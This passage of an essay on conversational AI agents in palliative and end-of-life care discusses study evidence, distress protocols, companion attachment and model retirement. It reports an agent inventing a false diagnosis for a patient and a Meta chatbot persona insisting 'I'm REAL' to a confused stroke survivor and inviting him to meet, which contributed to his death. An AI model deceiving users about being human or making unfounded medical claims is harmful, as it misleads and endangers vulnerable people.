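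Patients rated the experience well. Fifty-two of the 55 called the agent completely respectful, though only 36 gave the top rating for ease of conversation. On a five-point scale of feeling heard and understood, they gave the agent an average of 4.25 and their physicians 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a calculation from the published figures shows that the data would also fit a true gap of about half a point in the physicians' favour.

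In several early conversations, seriously ill patients became tearful and the agent replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". This is the most worrying observation, and these numbers don't include it. Clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, because they haven't had the patient's experience, and software has even less basis for claiming to understand it. The agent made this mistake even though its developers had trained the model specifically to respond to distress.

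A patient could cry, hear the wrong reply, answer the remaining questions and still count among the 49 completions. Rahman and colleagues noticed the problem only because staff were in the room. They did not measure distress, and they last contacted patients for a survey straight after the conversation. The study shows that most older emergency patients will finish a short conversation with such an agent and rate it favorably, but not whether any of them were upset that night.

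### What 55 conversations can prove

One hallucination in 55 conversations is a rate of 1.8%, but the true rate could be much higher. A researcher can estimate an upper limit by ruling out any rate that would produce at most one hallucination in 55 conversations less than 5% of the time.

All the technical failures in the ED GOAL-AI study came in the first 23 conversations, before the team repaired the software, and the last 32 had none. If an agent fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of 32 in a row without a failure is (1 − p)³², which equals 0.05 when p = 8.9%. An agent that fails in nearly one conversation in eleven would therefore still complete 32 conversations without a failure about once in twenty attempts.

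For the single hallucination, the researcher sets the chance of at most one failure to 5%: (1 − p)⁵⁵ + 55p(1 − p)⁵⁴ = 0.05, which gives p = 8.3%. Researchers often report a stricter, two-sided limit, which is 9.7% for one failure in 55 and 10.9% for none in 32. By either method, the study is compatible with an agent that gives a false diagnosis to almost one patient in ten.

The figures suggest that the repair helped. If it had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2.6% chance of all four technical failures falling within the first 23 of the 55 conversations. But a single failure, such as one false diagnosis, would have had a 42% chance of falling there anyway, so the study provides almost no evidence that the repair stopped false diagnoses. The team traced the problems to the way the software managed its short-term record of the conversation. This explains repeated questions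 better than invented facts, because an agent that loses track of what it has asked will ask again, but language models also invent facts when their record of the conversation is intact.

A failure rate that seems tolerable for a five-minute session is much more serious when a patient talks to an agent every day. The figures in the last column below are for 180 conversations over six months, assuming each has the same chance of failure.

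| Conversations in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate that still fits | Chance of at least one failure for a daily user at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 16% |

No hospice could recruit enough patients for the bottom row. Developers can get closer to that number by running thousands of test conversations with simulated patients, who can't be hurt. These tests will catch many false diagnoses and repeated questions before a real patient hears them, but they are less useful for learning how the agent treats someone who mumbles, weeps or changes the subject.

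The figures in the table also assume that someone notices every failure. That is a fair assumption for a false diagnosis when a staff member is in the room, but a poor one for an agent in a patient's home if a researcher reads a sample of transcripts once a week. Updating the language model also weakens the evidence, because a record without failures applies only to the version that was tested.

The mix of patients also matters. Even if none of the 20 seriously ill patients in the ED GOAL-AI study had experienced a failure, a true failure rate of 14% among such patients would still be consistent with that result. A team that wants to use the agent in a hospice therefore knows less about the risks there than the total of 55 suggests.

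### The Boston tablet agent

One team put an agent in the homes of people who might be near death. PlainTrial's *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*, a copy of the registry record (NCT02750865), describes a randomised trial at Boston Medical Center for outpatients with a life expectancy of less than a year. Half were to receive usual care. The others would also take home a tablet with an animated character that talked to them every day for six months.

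Timothy Bickmore, the computer scientist who designed the agent, described it in Northeastern University's *Professor designs chatbot to help, comfort patients in last years* (2017). The agent greeted patients by name, chatted a little and offered a choice of activities, from guided meditation to help with naming someone to make medical decisions for them. It also told stories to keep them company. Clinicians and, in some cases, chaplains helped plan the dialogue in advance.

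Patients answered by choosing from options on the screen. Bickmore said the team did this "for safety reasons", because patients might treat the agent as an authority on their health, and if they could ask anything, it might give harmful advice. A scripted agent can't invent a diagnosis, but patients can tell it only what its designers expected. A man who is terrified of choking to death can tell the agent only if that fear is one of the options.

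The system also sent alerts about patients' symptoms to a nurse, who could bring in palliative care. A newer trial gives some support to this part of the design. HealthDay's *App-Facilitated Palliative Care Improves HRQoL in Advanced Cancer* (2026) reports that an app for monitoring symptoms, combined with follow-up by nurses, helped maintain quality of life in people who had stopped drug treatment for advanced cancer. That app did not hold conversations, so the trial did not test whether software can safely discuss death.

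The Boston trial could have answered that question. The researchers planned a second random assignment among patients who received the agent. Some would get only help with medication, exercise, symptoms and stress, while others would also get conversations about spiritual needs and advance care planning. Comparing the two groups would show whether talk about the end of life made daily use of an agent better or worse. The main outcome was quality of life, which researchers asked about by phone every month. According to NIH's *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care* (2020), a record of the trial's funding, the researchers also planned to measure depression, anxiety and social isolation.

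The trial ran from August 2017 to October 2022 with 367 participants, possibly including relatives who enrolled alongside patients. Four years later, the team does not appear to have published its outcomes. Bickmore's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists his journal articles up to November 2024, and none reports them. This doesn't show that the agent harmed anyone, or that it was safe. But people with perhaps a year to live spent up to six months of it in the trial, and other researchers still can't learn from what happened to them.

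Even good results would not cover some important patients. The eligibility rules, as reproduced by Syfrah (2016), a website that republishes trial records, excluded anyone who was in hospice, already under the palliative care team or suicidal. The agent was therefore given to people at an earlier stage of dying than Arthur, the fictional hospice patient with two months to live.

### Why patients' preferences don't show safety

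Supporters of conversational agents can point to evidence that patients like the way AI writes. CAPC's *A Sentiment-Based Comparison of AI and Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Palliative Care* summarises an analysis of data from PALL-AI, a trial in which cancer patients compared empathic statements written by AI and by palliative care physicians. The statements addressed fear and anxiety over cancer treatment, and 72.4% of the patients preferred the AI's.

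The PALL-AI researchers gave the AI and the physicians the same prompt and kept their statements to a similar length, so length can't explain the result. HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* describes a survey of 1,455 patients at Duke University, who also preferred messages drafted by AI when they didn't know who had written them, but those messages tended to be longer and more detailed. The PALL-AI researchers attributed their result to tone. The AI's statements were uniformly positive, while the physicians' included negative sentiment, and patients tended to prefer language that expressed trust or joy.

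This is good evidence that an AI can write a comforting sentence. A conversation is harder because the AI must respond to whatever the patient says next. If a patient says she has decided against more chemotherapy, a hopeful reply about staying strong for the next round could suggest she made the wrong choice. A physician's sadder sentence might be rated lower in a survey but be closer to what she needs to hear.

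Preference ratings also reflect what most people liked, whereas safety depends largely on what happens to a few. If 99 patients loved every reply and the agent told the hundredth that she had a tumour she didn't have, it would still win almost any survey. "I completely understand" might also rate well with someone who read it calmly on paper, even though a crying patient might react differently.

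The people who answer such surveys may not be those most at risk. Veeva's *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship* describes a registered survey of 202 people with a very similar design, probably the source of the PALL-AI data. The survey excluded people with delirium or active suicidal thoughts, a reasonable precaution, so its results can't show how either group would react to relentlessly positive language.

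### Ernest Quintana and the doctor on the screen

People often cite the case of Ernest Quintana as a warning about machines that deliver bad news, although no AI took part in the conversation. Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, went by ambulance to a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, on 3 March 2019 because he couldn't breathe. The following evening, a wheeled robot with a video screen came into his intensive care room. A doctor on the screen told him that he had no working lung left and might not get home, and he died the next day.

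His family already knew he was dying. They objected to how he heard that the end was so close. His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him when a nurse told her that a doctor would be coming round, and she expected a routine visit. As CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) reports, Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and the machine couldn't reach the other side of the bed. Wilharm had to repeat the doctor's words to him. His daughter Catherine said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". She also told ABC7 Chicago that the doctor had shown no compassion and was reading a script. (She had left the hospital room shortly before the visit, and Wilharm filmed it.)

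Kaiser Permanente offered condolences and regretted falling short of the family's expectations, but disputed the story. It said its staff had been discussing the diagnosis and prognosis in person since Quintana arrived, and that the video call was an urgent follow-up with a specialist who would not otherwise have been available that evening. It also objected to the word "robot", because a live physician was speaking, and said a nurse was in the room.

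Accounts of the nurse's role differ. Krasniansky's *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* mentions an allegation that Quintana did not get the bedside support that hospital policy required. But ABC7 Chicago noted that an employee is visible in the background of Wilharm's video, and MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) describes a nurse who stayed silent. Most likely, a nurse was present but did little to help. A hospital can therefore follow a rule requiring someone in the room and still leave a patient's granddaughter to break the news.

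Everything that went wrong concerned how the doctor's words reached the patient. Nobody had warned the family what the visit was about, the machine stood on the wrong side of the bed, and Wilharm did not recognise the doctor. A doctor in the room could also have mumbled into a patient's deaf ear or read from notes. Steve Pantilat, a palliative care physician who did not know the details of the case, told CBS News that video visits could be warm and intimate, and that not all in-person conversations are compassionate.

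A large trial supports Pantilat. Greer, Temel and colleagues (2024), in *Telehealth vs In-Person Early Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Lung Cancer*, randomly assigned 1,250 people at 22 American cancer centres to see a palliative care clinician by video or in person at least every four weeks. After 24 weeks, average quality of life was 99.7 with video and 97.7 in person, on a scale from 0 to 136. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than four points as equivalent, and the result narrowly met that standard. Satisfaction and mood did not differ between the groups. The ED GOAL-AI team set no equivalence margin when it compared the agent with physicians.

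Patients in the trial's video group first met their clinician in person to build rapport, whereas Quintana's specialist was a stranger to Wilharm. Relatives and other caregivers also took part in fewer of the video group's visits (36.6% against 49.7%), so a clinician who relies on video may need to make a point of inviting them. The trial is weaker evidence about the last days of life, because its patients had received their diagnosis within the previous 12 weeks and the main comparison covers only the 620 with a quality-of-life score at 24 weeks.

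To decide whether a problem comes from the communication channel or the AI, a developer can ask whether it would also have happened to a skilled human speaking through the same device. In the ED GOAL-AI study, the audio failure would have happened to a human too, so it calls for better equipment and a sound check. The false diagnosis almost certainly would not have, so it needs a software fix. The clumsy replies to tearful patients fall somewhere in between, because the model received only text, but a person reading the same text might have recognised the sadness in it.

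Before a patient's first session with an agent that talks about dying, someone should test the volume, put the device on the side where he hears better, tell him what the conversation will be about, and ask whether he would like anyone with him. The agent should never be the one to tell him that he has days to live, however well it phrases the news. When he then asks what will happen to him, a clinician can answer, but the agent's rules would forbid it to.

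### A distress protocol

A distress protocol is a written plan for noticing a participant's distress, pausing or stopping the session, and bringing in a human. The ED GOAL-AI team's plan was to stop the session and call in a trained physician, which is a sound start for a five-minute conversation in a busy hospital. A study with dying patients, especially one that runs for weeks, needs a plan with more detail about what should trigger it and what happens the next day.

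The plan should treat tears, burden and boundary violations differently from the outset. For Arthur, it might look like this:

| Trigger | What the agent does | Who comes |
|---|---|---|
| He cries | Acknowledges it in a few plain words, waits, and asks whether he wants to continue, change the subject or stop | The trained person nearby looks in |
| He sounds tired or gives very short answers | Offers to stop for the day | Nobody, unless he wants company |
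| He says he is frightened, panicking or in bad pain | Stops the questions | A nurse, within minutes |
| The agent makes a statement about his diagnosis, prognosis or treatment | Stops, even if he seems calm | A clinician who can correct it, within the hour |
| He says he wants to die or might hurt himself | Stops the questions and stays on the line | A nurse or doctor, immediately |

The agent can't detect all of these, so a person must be able to see or hear Arthur and trigger the pause. The agent is also unreliable at detecting its own mistakes, so a separate program should check each reply for medical statements before the voice speaks it, and block any it finds. Some will get through, which is another reason for a person to follow the first sessions live.

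The agent should pause the conversation and, as when a patient seems confused, say that it is a computer program and is asking Maria, the nurse on duty, to come. Abrupt silence could feel like a punishment for saying something upsetting. The agent should not say that Maria is on her way until she has accepted the alert. If she doesn't accept it within two minutes, the alert should go to a second person.

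The protocol depends on having staff available. If nobody can respond at three in the morning, the agent shouldn't bring up dying then. Arthur may well bring it up himself, since fear often keeps people awake, and the agent can listen and offer to call the night nurse.

Maria should read the last few lines of the conversation before she goes in, so that Arthur doesn't have to repeat the worst part. She needs training and probably twenty free minutes to talk with him about it. After a boundary violation, she or a doctor should tell him exactly what was wrong: "The program said that your cancer has spread to your brain. That isn't true, and nothing in your scans suggests it." A vague apology for a technical problem would leave him wondering. She should also ask whether he has told anyone else or made a decision because of it.

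**Follow-up.** Someone should ask Arthur how distressed he feels, on a scale from 0 to 10, before his first session, and again that evening, the next day and a week later. Patients who heard a false medical statement need the same follow-up even if they seemed untroubled. The first score matters because a man with two months to live has many other reasons to be distressed. His score could still rise because his pain has worsened, so only a comparison group, like the one in the Boston trial, can show whether patients who talk to an agent fare worse than they would have without it.

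For each event, the team should record what the patient and the agent said, which version of the software was running, how long help took to arrive and how the patient was a week later. The team should tell the ethics committee within one working day about any boundary violation or lasting harm. The published results should give separate counts for patients who cried, who found a session burdensome, who suffered lasting harm and who heard something the agent should not have said. They should also include how many conversations a person checked, because a finding of no serious failures means little if nobody read most of the transcripts.

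Before the first patient enrols, staff should rehearse the whole procedure, including at night and at a weekend. A colleague can play the patient and say something alarming to the agent while the others time how long a person takes to reach the bed.

### A patient who says he wants to die

On a Sunday evening, the agent asks Arthur what would matter most to him if time became short, and he answers, "I just want to die." His answer could mean at least three things, and each calls for a different response.

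The patient may have accepted his death. Perhaps he has had a good life, is tired, and would be content not to wake up tomorrow. If so, he doesn't need a suicide assessment that treats him as a danger to himself, and he might find it insulting. Maria should still ask about his pain and breathing, since some people who say they are ready to die would feel differently after a better night. If he is at peace and wants to finish the conversation, the session can continue.

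The patient may be asking for assisted dying, which some places, such as Oregon and Canada, allow under strict conditions. The agent must not advise him on it, talk him out of it or help him with the forms. It should tell him that this is a question for his doctor and that it will pass on what he said. A remark to an agent in a study is not a formal request, but the team shouldn't leave it in a transcript to be found later. His doctor should talk to him promptly and explain what the local law permits. Where assisted dying is illegal, he still deserves a conversation about what he fears and how palliative care can help.

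Or he may intend to kill himself. Perhaps he has been hiding his morphine tablets and plans to take them tonight. Someone must then stay with him while the clinical team removes the tablets and arranges an urgent mental health assessment. His participation in the study should stop, at least until clinicians independent of the research team judge it safe to ask whether he wants to resume.

These meanings can overlap. A man who has accepted his death in general may become suicidal after a dreadful day, and someone who asks about assisted dying may also be depressed. Tone, facial expression and years of acquaintance help a nurse tell the difference. The agent has only five words of text, so it should not try to classify them. It should always stop asking questions, say that it is getting someone, and send Maria the patient's exact words. A summary such as "patient expressed suicidal ideation"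 would present one interpretation as fact before anyone had asked him what he meant.

Calling a person every time Arthur talks about dying can harm him. If he was only saying that he felt ready, and three worried people hurry in, he will learn not to say it again, and the agent will have made him lonelier. The protocol should send one calm nurse who knows him and can fetch more help if needed. The agent should still alert her when his meaning is unclear, because missing a suicide is far worse than sending her unnecessarily.

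A trial that excludes suicidal patients, as the Boston trial did, still needs all of these safeguards. Screening assesses a patient's state of mind only on the day he enrols, and his illness may get much worse over the following six months.

Arthur should also know about the rule before he starts. At enrolment, a researcher could tell him, "If you say you want to die, the program will always call a nurse, even if you only mean that you're ready." He can then decide whether to say such things to the agent or only to someone he trusts not to raise an alarm.

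## Isolation, attachment and the loss of an AI companion

If Arthur, the invented hospice patient with no visitors, tired of a voice agent and switched it off, he would have only people doing their jobs to talk to, whereas a married patient could talk to her husband. If the agent talks to him every day, it could become his main source of conversation within a week or two.

Other people also correct an agent's mistakes. If it says something odd about morphine, a daughter might object that the doctor said otherwise, but nobody will say this to Arthur. No one is likely to notice, either, if he starts sending the hospice volunteer away because he prefers the agent.

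Isolation also makes it harder for Arthur to refuse to join the study. In *Caution With Chatbots?*, Gauntlett-Gilbert describes a patient who can supposedly choose between a chatbot now and a human therapist in four months. Arthur expects to live for two months, so the second option is worthless to him. Researchers can give him a real choice by arranging human company, such as weekly visits from a volunteer, whether or not he joins the study.

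### Comfort, attachment, dependence and replacement

Someone who talks to an agent for an hour a day may simply enjoy it or may be unable to stop, so researchers need to ask about more than how much someone uses an agent.

| | Meaning | How it might look in Arthur | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | He feels better during a conversation or soon after | He settles more easily after talking about his old bus routes | Nothing |
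| Attachment | He has a bond with the agent and would miss it | He looks forward to the morning conversation and is sad when it ends | Plan early for how the conversations will end |
| Dependence | He relies on it so much that he is distressed without it or can't limit his use | He panics while the tablet is charging, and talks until three in the morning although he is exhausted | Find out what he is afraid of, and offer a person at the worst times |
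| Replacement of human contact | The agent takes up time he would have spent with people | He tells the volunteer not to come | Schedule the agent around visits |

The definition of dependence follows *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026). Attachment to an AI companion is not in itself a harm, any more than attachment to a dog or a radio presenter is, but it does mean that taking the companion away will be painful for the patient.

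### Evidence on companions and loneliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how attachment develops. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted as if it wanted a relationship, and assigned participants to them at random. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, while the others debated government policy.

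Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those who used warmer versions of the AI scored about six points higher than those who used colder ones. Across all versions, sadness rose by about two points a week, mainly because it increased in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Their sense that the AI understood them fell over the same period. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment of the AI declined, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

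The warmer versions improved participants' mood at the time, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues found that typical models released in 2025 are about that warm. A hospice that installs an ordinary commercial model may therefore be choosing roughly the amount of warmth that produces the most attachment.

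Two smaller trials compared chatbots with other daily activities. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students. Each day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a better mood than journaling did, but it reduced loneliness no more than journaling. The researchers suspect that people also need a chance to care for someone else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the other trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word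 games were more habit-forming.

Longer studies have found more worrying results but can't establish cause as firmly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Through this route, chatbot use one standard deviation above average predicted wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The study measured both chatbot use and human contact at follow-up, so some people may have turned to chatbots because they had already lost touch with friends.

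Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate these possibilities in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries, four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question, an increase in social chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse effect, with people who felt less connected going on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

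The two best surveys of isolated users, the group that matters most here, seem to disagree. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports on 1,131 Character.AI users. Intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing among those with small social networks, especially if they had come mainly for companionship. Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, and found that the 168 who used AI for company were less lonely than the others. The gap was largest among people with the fewest human contacts, at 1.6 points on a short loneliness scale, compared with 0.7 points among the well connected.

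These findings can be reconciled because the comparisons were different. The Stanford researchers compared heavy users with light users, while the main comparison in Guangzhou was between people who used AI for company and people who did not. Among the Guangzhou users, those who were more dependent were also lonelier. It may be that some AI company helps an isolated person but dependence on it does not. A single survey can't show whether loneliness or AI use came first, so it is also possible that neither affects loneliness and that the loneliest people in Guangzhou never tried AI company.

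Experiments with older people are too small to settle whether AI companions reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials, with a total of 95 people in each arm, and found no significant effect on loneliness. The margin of error was wide enough to include both a very large benefit and a very large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a more encouraging two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which those with a care robot improved on measures of both isolation and loneliness. It also includes other robot studies that found no significant change.

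None of these studies was designed to examine dying people. The Boston tablet trial might have filled that gap, but its outcomes have not appeared. *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* comes closer to the right setting, but it reports what hospice staff and caregivers thought about companions for people with dementia, not outcomes for patients who used one. Their opinions differed. One caregiver thought a robot pet wouldn't mind how silly their father had become as he lost language, while a hospice nurse warned that patients could easily confuse AI output with reality.

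A short life expectancy changes how much each finding matters. Losing friends slowly over a year is a serious harm to a student but may never affect Arthur, who has two months left and no friends who visit. A slightly better mood this afternoon is worth more to him than to the student, even if it does nothing for his loneliness. But attachment formed within four weeks in the British trial, so Arthur has time to become attached to the agent and then lose it.

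### Who spoke through the Care Coach avatar

*A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams* (Bott, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) did not really test AI, though people might cite it as proof that AI companions help hospital patients. The study included 95 patients over 65 in a New York hospital. The 41 patients on two wards each got a tablet with an animated dog or cat that talked to them, comforted them and asked whether they needed the toilet. The 54 patients on a third ward instead had a daily visit of about 15 minutes from a research assistant.

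Employees whom the company called health advocates watched and listened to patients through the tablet around the clock and typed the animal's replies, which software read aloud. They followed scripts for tasks such as preventing falls, but also chatted with patients about their families and the news. They checked on each patient about 71 times a day and spent about an hour a day observing or talking to them.

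Average loneliness fell from 4.98 to 3.76 on a scale from 3 to 9 among patients with the avatar, a cartoon dog, and from 4.72 to 4.35 among the others. This is modest evidence that a person's attention helps even when it comes through an avatar. Patients were not randomly assigned, and delirium was more common in the avatar group at enrolment (12 of 29 patients assessed, compared with 6 of 48 in the other group).

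Research assistants obtained consent and showed patients how the avatar worked, but the article does not specify whether they told patients that a stranger was watching and typing. Patients could ask the avatar for privacy, but someone who believed it was only software would have little reason to ask. He might undress in front of it or tell it something he would never tell an employee. Relatives or other proxies could consent for patients who were unable to, and with so much delirium on the wards, some patients probably couldn't have understood the arrangement however well anyone explained it.

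A modern agent raises the opposite worry, that a patient will believe a person is there when nobody is.

### Whether simulated care deceives

Gauntlett-Gilbert argues that a chatbot that seems to care is hard to reconcile with valid consent. People readily attribute understanding to software, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a 1960s program that imitated a counsellor. A company that builds a warm chatbot can therefore expect vulnerable people to feel that it cares about them, although it doesn't. Consent to health care requires honesty, so users would have to be told clearly that the chatbot will never offer true care or empathy, even if they come to feel that it does. On this view, a chatbot can be reliable but not trustworthy, because trustworthiness requires the capacity to care.

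A patient who knows that the agent is a machine may still want its company. Adults cry at films without believing the characters are real, and some patients accept a sugar pill knowing that it is one. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes research on users of a social chatbot who knew they were talking to a machine and still found the conversations valuable. In *Caring over computing*, a professional in dementia care imagined being lonely and getting company from ChatGPT, and said, "I would not see a problem with that." If Arthur fully understands what the agent is, refusing him this company for the sake of honesty would be patronising.

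Gauntlett-Gilbert answers that nobody thinks a novel understands them because a novel doesn't respond personally to its reader. This is a good point, but it shows only that people are more tempted to believe a chatbot understands them. Feeling cared for is also different from believing that someone cares, so Arthur can have the feeling without making any mistake, just as he can feel fond of a bus.

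The British trial gives the deception argument better support. After a month, people with the warmer versions saw their AI as more of a friend than people with the colder versions did, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They also believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by about five points, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. Most participants still didn't believe that AI systems are conscious. But daily use shifted the beliefs of members of the general public within four weeks, which is another reason to use process consent.

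A harder case is a patient who knew at enrolment that the companion was an AI but has since forgotten. Suppose Arthur was lucid when he enrolled and joked about talking to a toaster. Five weeks later, he calls the voice Jean and asks when she is coming for tea.

The deception argument is now much stronger, because Arthur has a false belief about who is talking to him, the agent's friendly design helped to create it, and he may be unable to correct it. He chose to talk to a program, but that choice doesn't cover being mistaken about one unless somebody asked him about it in advance. A researcher should therefore ask at enrolment, "If you ever forget that the voice is a computer, would you like us to leave it on or switch it off?"

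Even if he said to leave the agent on, it must not pretend to be a person. When he invites Jean to tea, it could reply, "I'm a computer program, so I can't visit. Shall I ask someone to come and sit with you?" This is honest and offers him the company he seems to want. The agent needn't repeat the correction in every sentence if he is happily talking about buses. But if each reminder upsets him as though he had just lost a friend, staff should end the conversations and sit with him themselves, because the agent could avoid distressing him only by lying.

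If a patient in a study can't consent, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki allows them to stay in it only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. It also requires researchers to respect any sign of refusal.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 a false belief of this kind contributed to the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who was not terminally ill. A stroke in 2017 had left him unable to concentrate well enough to cook. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes how his social life had shrunk to his wife, his children and late-night messages to friends in Thailand. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

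He began messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, on Facebook Messenger. It flirted with him from the start. He told it in garbled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, Linda hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but got him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the station that evening and fell in the dark near a car park, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. Anyone could have had such a fall, but he was out that evening only because of the chatbot's invitation. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being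 Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the death as harm caused by the use of an AI system.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was an AI in a line at the top of the chat, which the first few messages pushed off the screen, and with "AI" in small type under the name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, appeared next to the name. For a man who struggled to process information, a direct answer to a direct question would have mattered far more than these labels. His daughter Julie said that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, he would probably not have believed that someone was waiting for him. Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still claiming to be real and suggesting dates.

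Wongbandue lived with his wife, and his family noticed that something was wrong, but they learned about the chatbot only when they looked at his phone the day after his fall. Someone who lives alone might leave the house without anyone trying to stop him. A hospice patient is usually too ill to catch a train, but he could wait up all night for a visitor who doesn't exist, or refuse a sedative to stay awake for her. Any agent for patients should therefore answer truthfully when asked whether it is a person, and developers should make it impossible for the agent to suggest meeting in person. Some American states require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but a reminder every few hours is no use if the chatbot contradicts it in between.

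### The retirement of GPT-4o

Taking an AI companion away can also cause harm, even if the companion itself caused none. In 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that some users loved for its warmth. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying customers within days because of protests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model 15 days later, on 13 February.

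OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, newer models offered similar warmth and more control over tone, and it wanted to focus on the models most people use. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also made the decision partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to limit. If so, OpenAI had a good reason to retire it, but users who had become attached to the model because of its warmth still suffered a loss.

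Even a tiny percentage of users can be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimate of daily users. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) calculated 800,000 from weekly users. The lower figure fits OpenAI's statement better because the company was describing daily use, but it depends on a rough estimate.

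A user called Mimi told TechRadar that Nova, the companion she had created with GPT-4o, had saved her life and helped her reconnect with people around her. She was angry about losing it and at a developer who had posted a joke invitation to the model's funeral. Another user, Abbey, told Jones that she considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion and was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Her account suggests that a companion can help with trauma and still take up most of the day. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. Reporters naturally found the users who cared most, so these accounts show that the loss can be severe but not how often it is.

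OpenAI moved users' existing conversations to newer models, which did not feel like the same companion to Mimi. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company has since given more notice. In its *Model release notes* from May 2026, it announced one retirement 30 days ahead and another 90 days ahead.

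For a patient with six weeks to live, 15 days is more than a third of the time she has left. Even with 90 days' notice, she would spend the rest of her life knowing that the companion was due to go. A hospice that relies on a company's model can't control when the model is withdrawn or how much notice patients get. A research team can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own equipment, as the ED GOAL-AI team did, and keeping the same version until the last participant no longer needs it.

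### When the study ends

A research team that takes back its tablets after collecting its last data does to its participants what OpenAI did to Mimi. The Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a clinical trial starts, for participants to keep receiving the intervention after the trial if they still need it and the trial has identified it as beneficial and reasonably safe. They can provide it themselves or through a health system or government. They must describe the arrangements when they ask for consent, and only an ethics committee can approve an exception.

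This rule works well for a drug that someone will take for years, but it gives Arthur little protection. Researchers may not know whether the agent is beneficial until they have analysed everyone's data, and he will have died by then. He may also not "need" the agent medically, even if its morning greeting is the thing he looks forward to most. A team could therefore comply with the rule and still remove his tablet when he has three weeks to live.

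**Continued access.** The simplest solution is to stop collecting data but leave the agent with Arthur until he dies or no longer wants it. This takes fewer resources than one might expect. If ten participants are alive when the study closes and live for another six weeks on average, the team has to support 420 patient-days. The Care Coach researchers set a partial precedent by letting patients take the avatar with them when they left hospital. Someone must still read and respond to alerts, because otherwise Arthur would keep using the software without the protection of the study's distress protocol.

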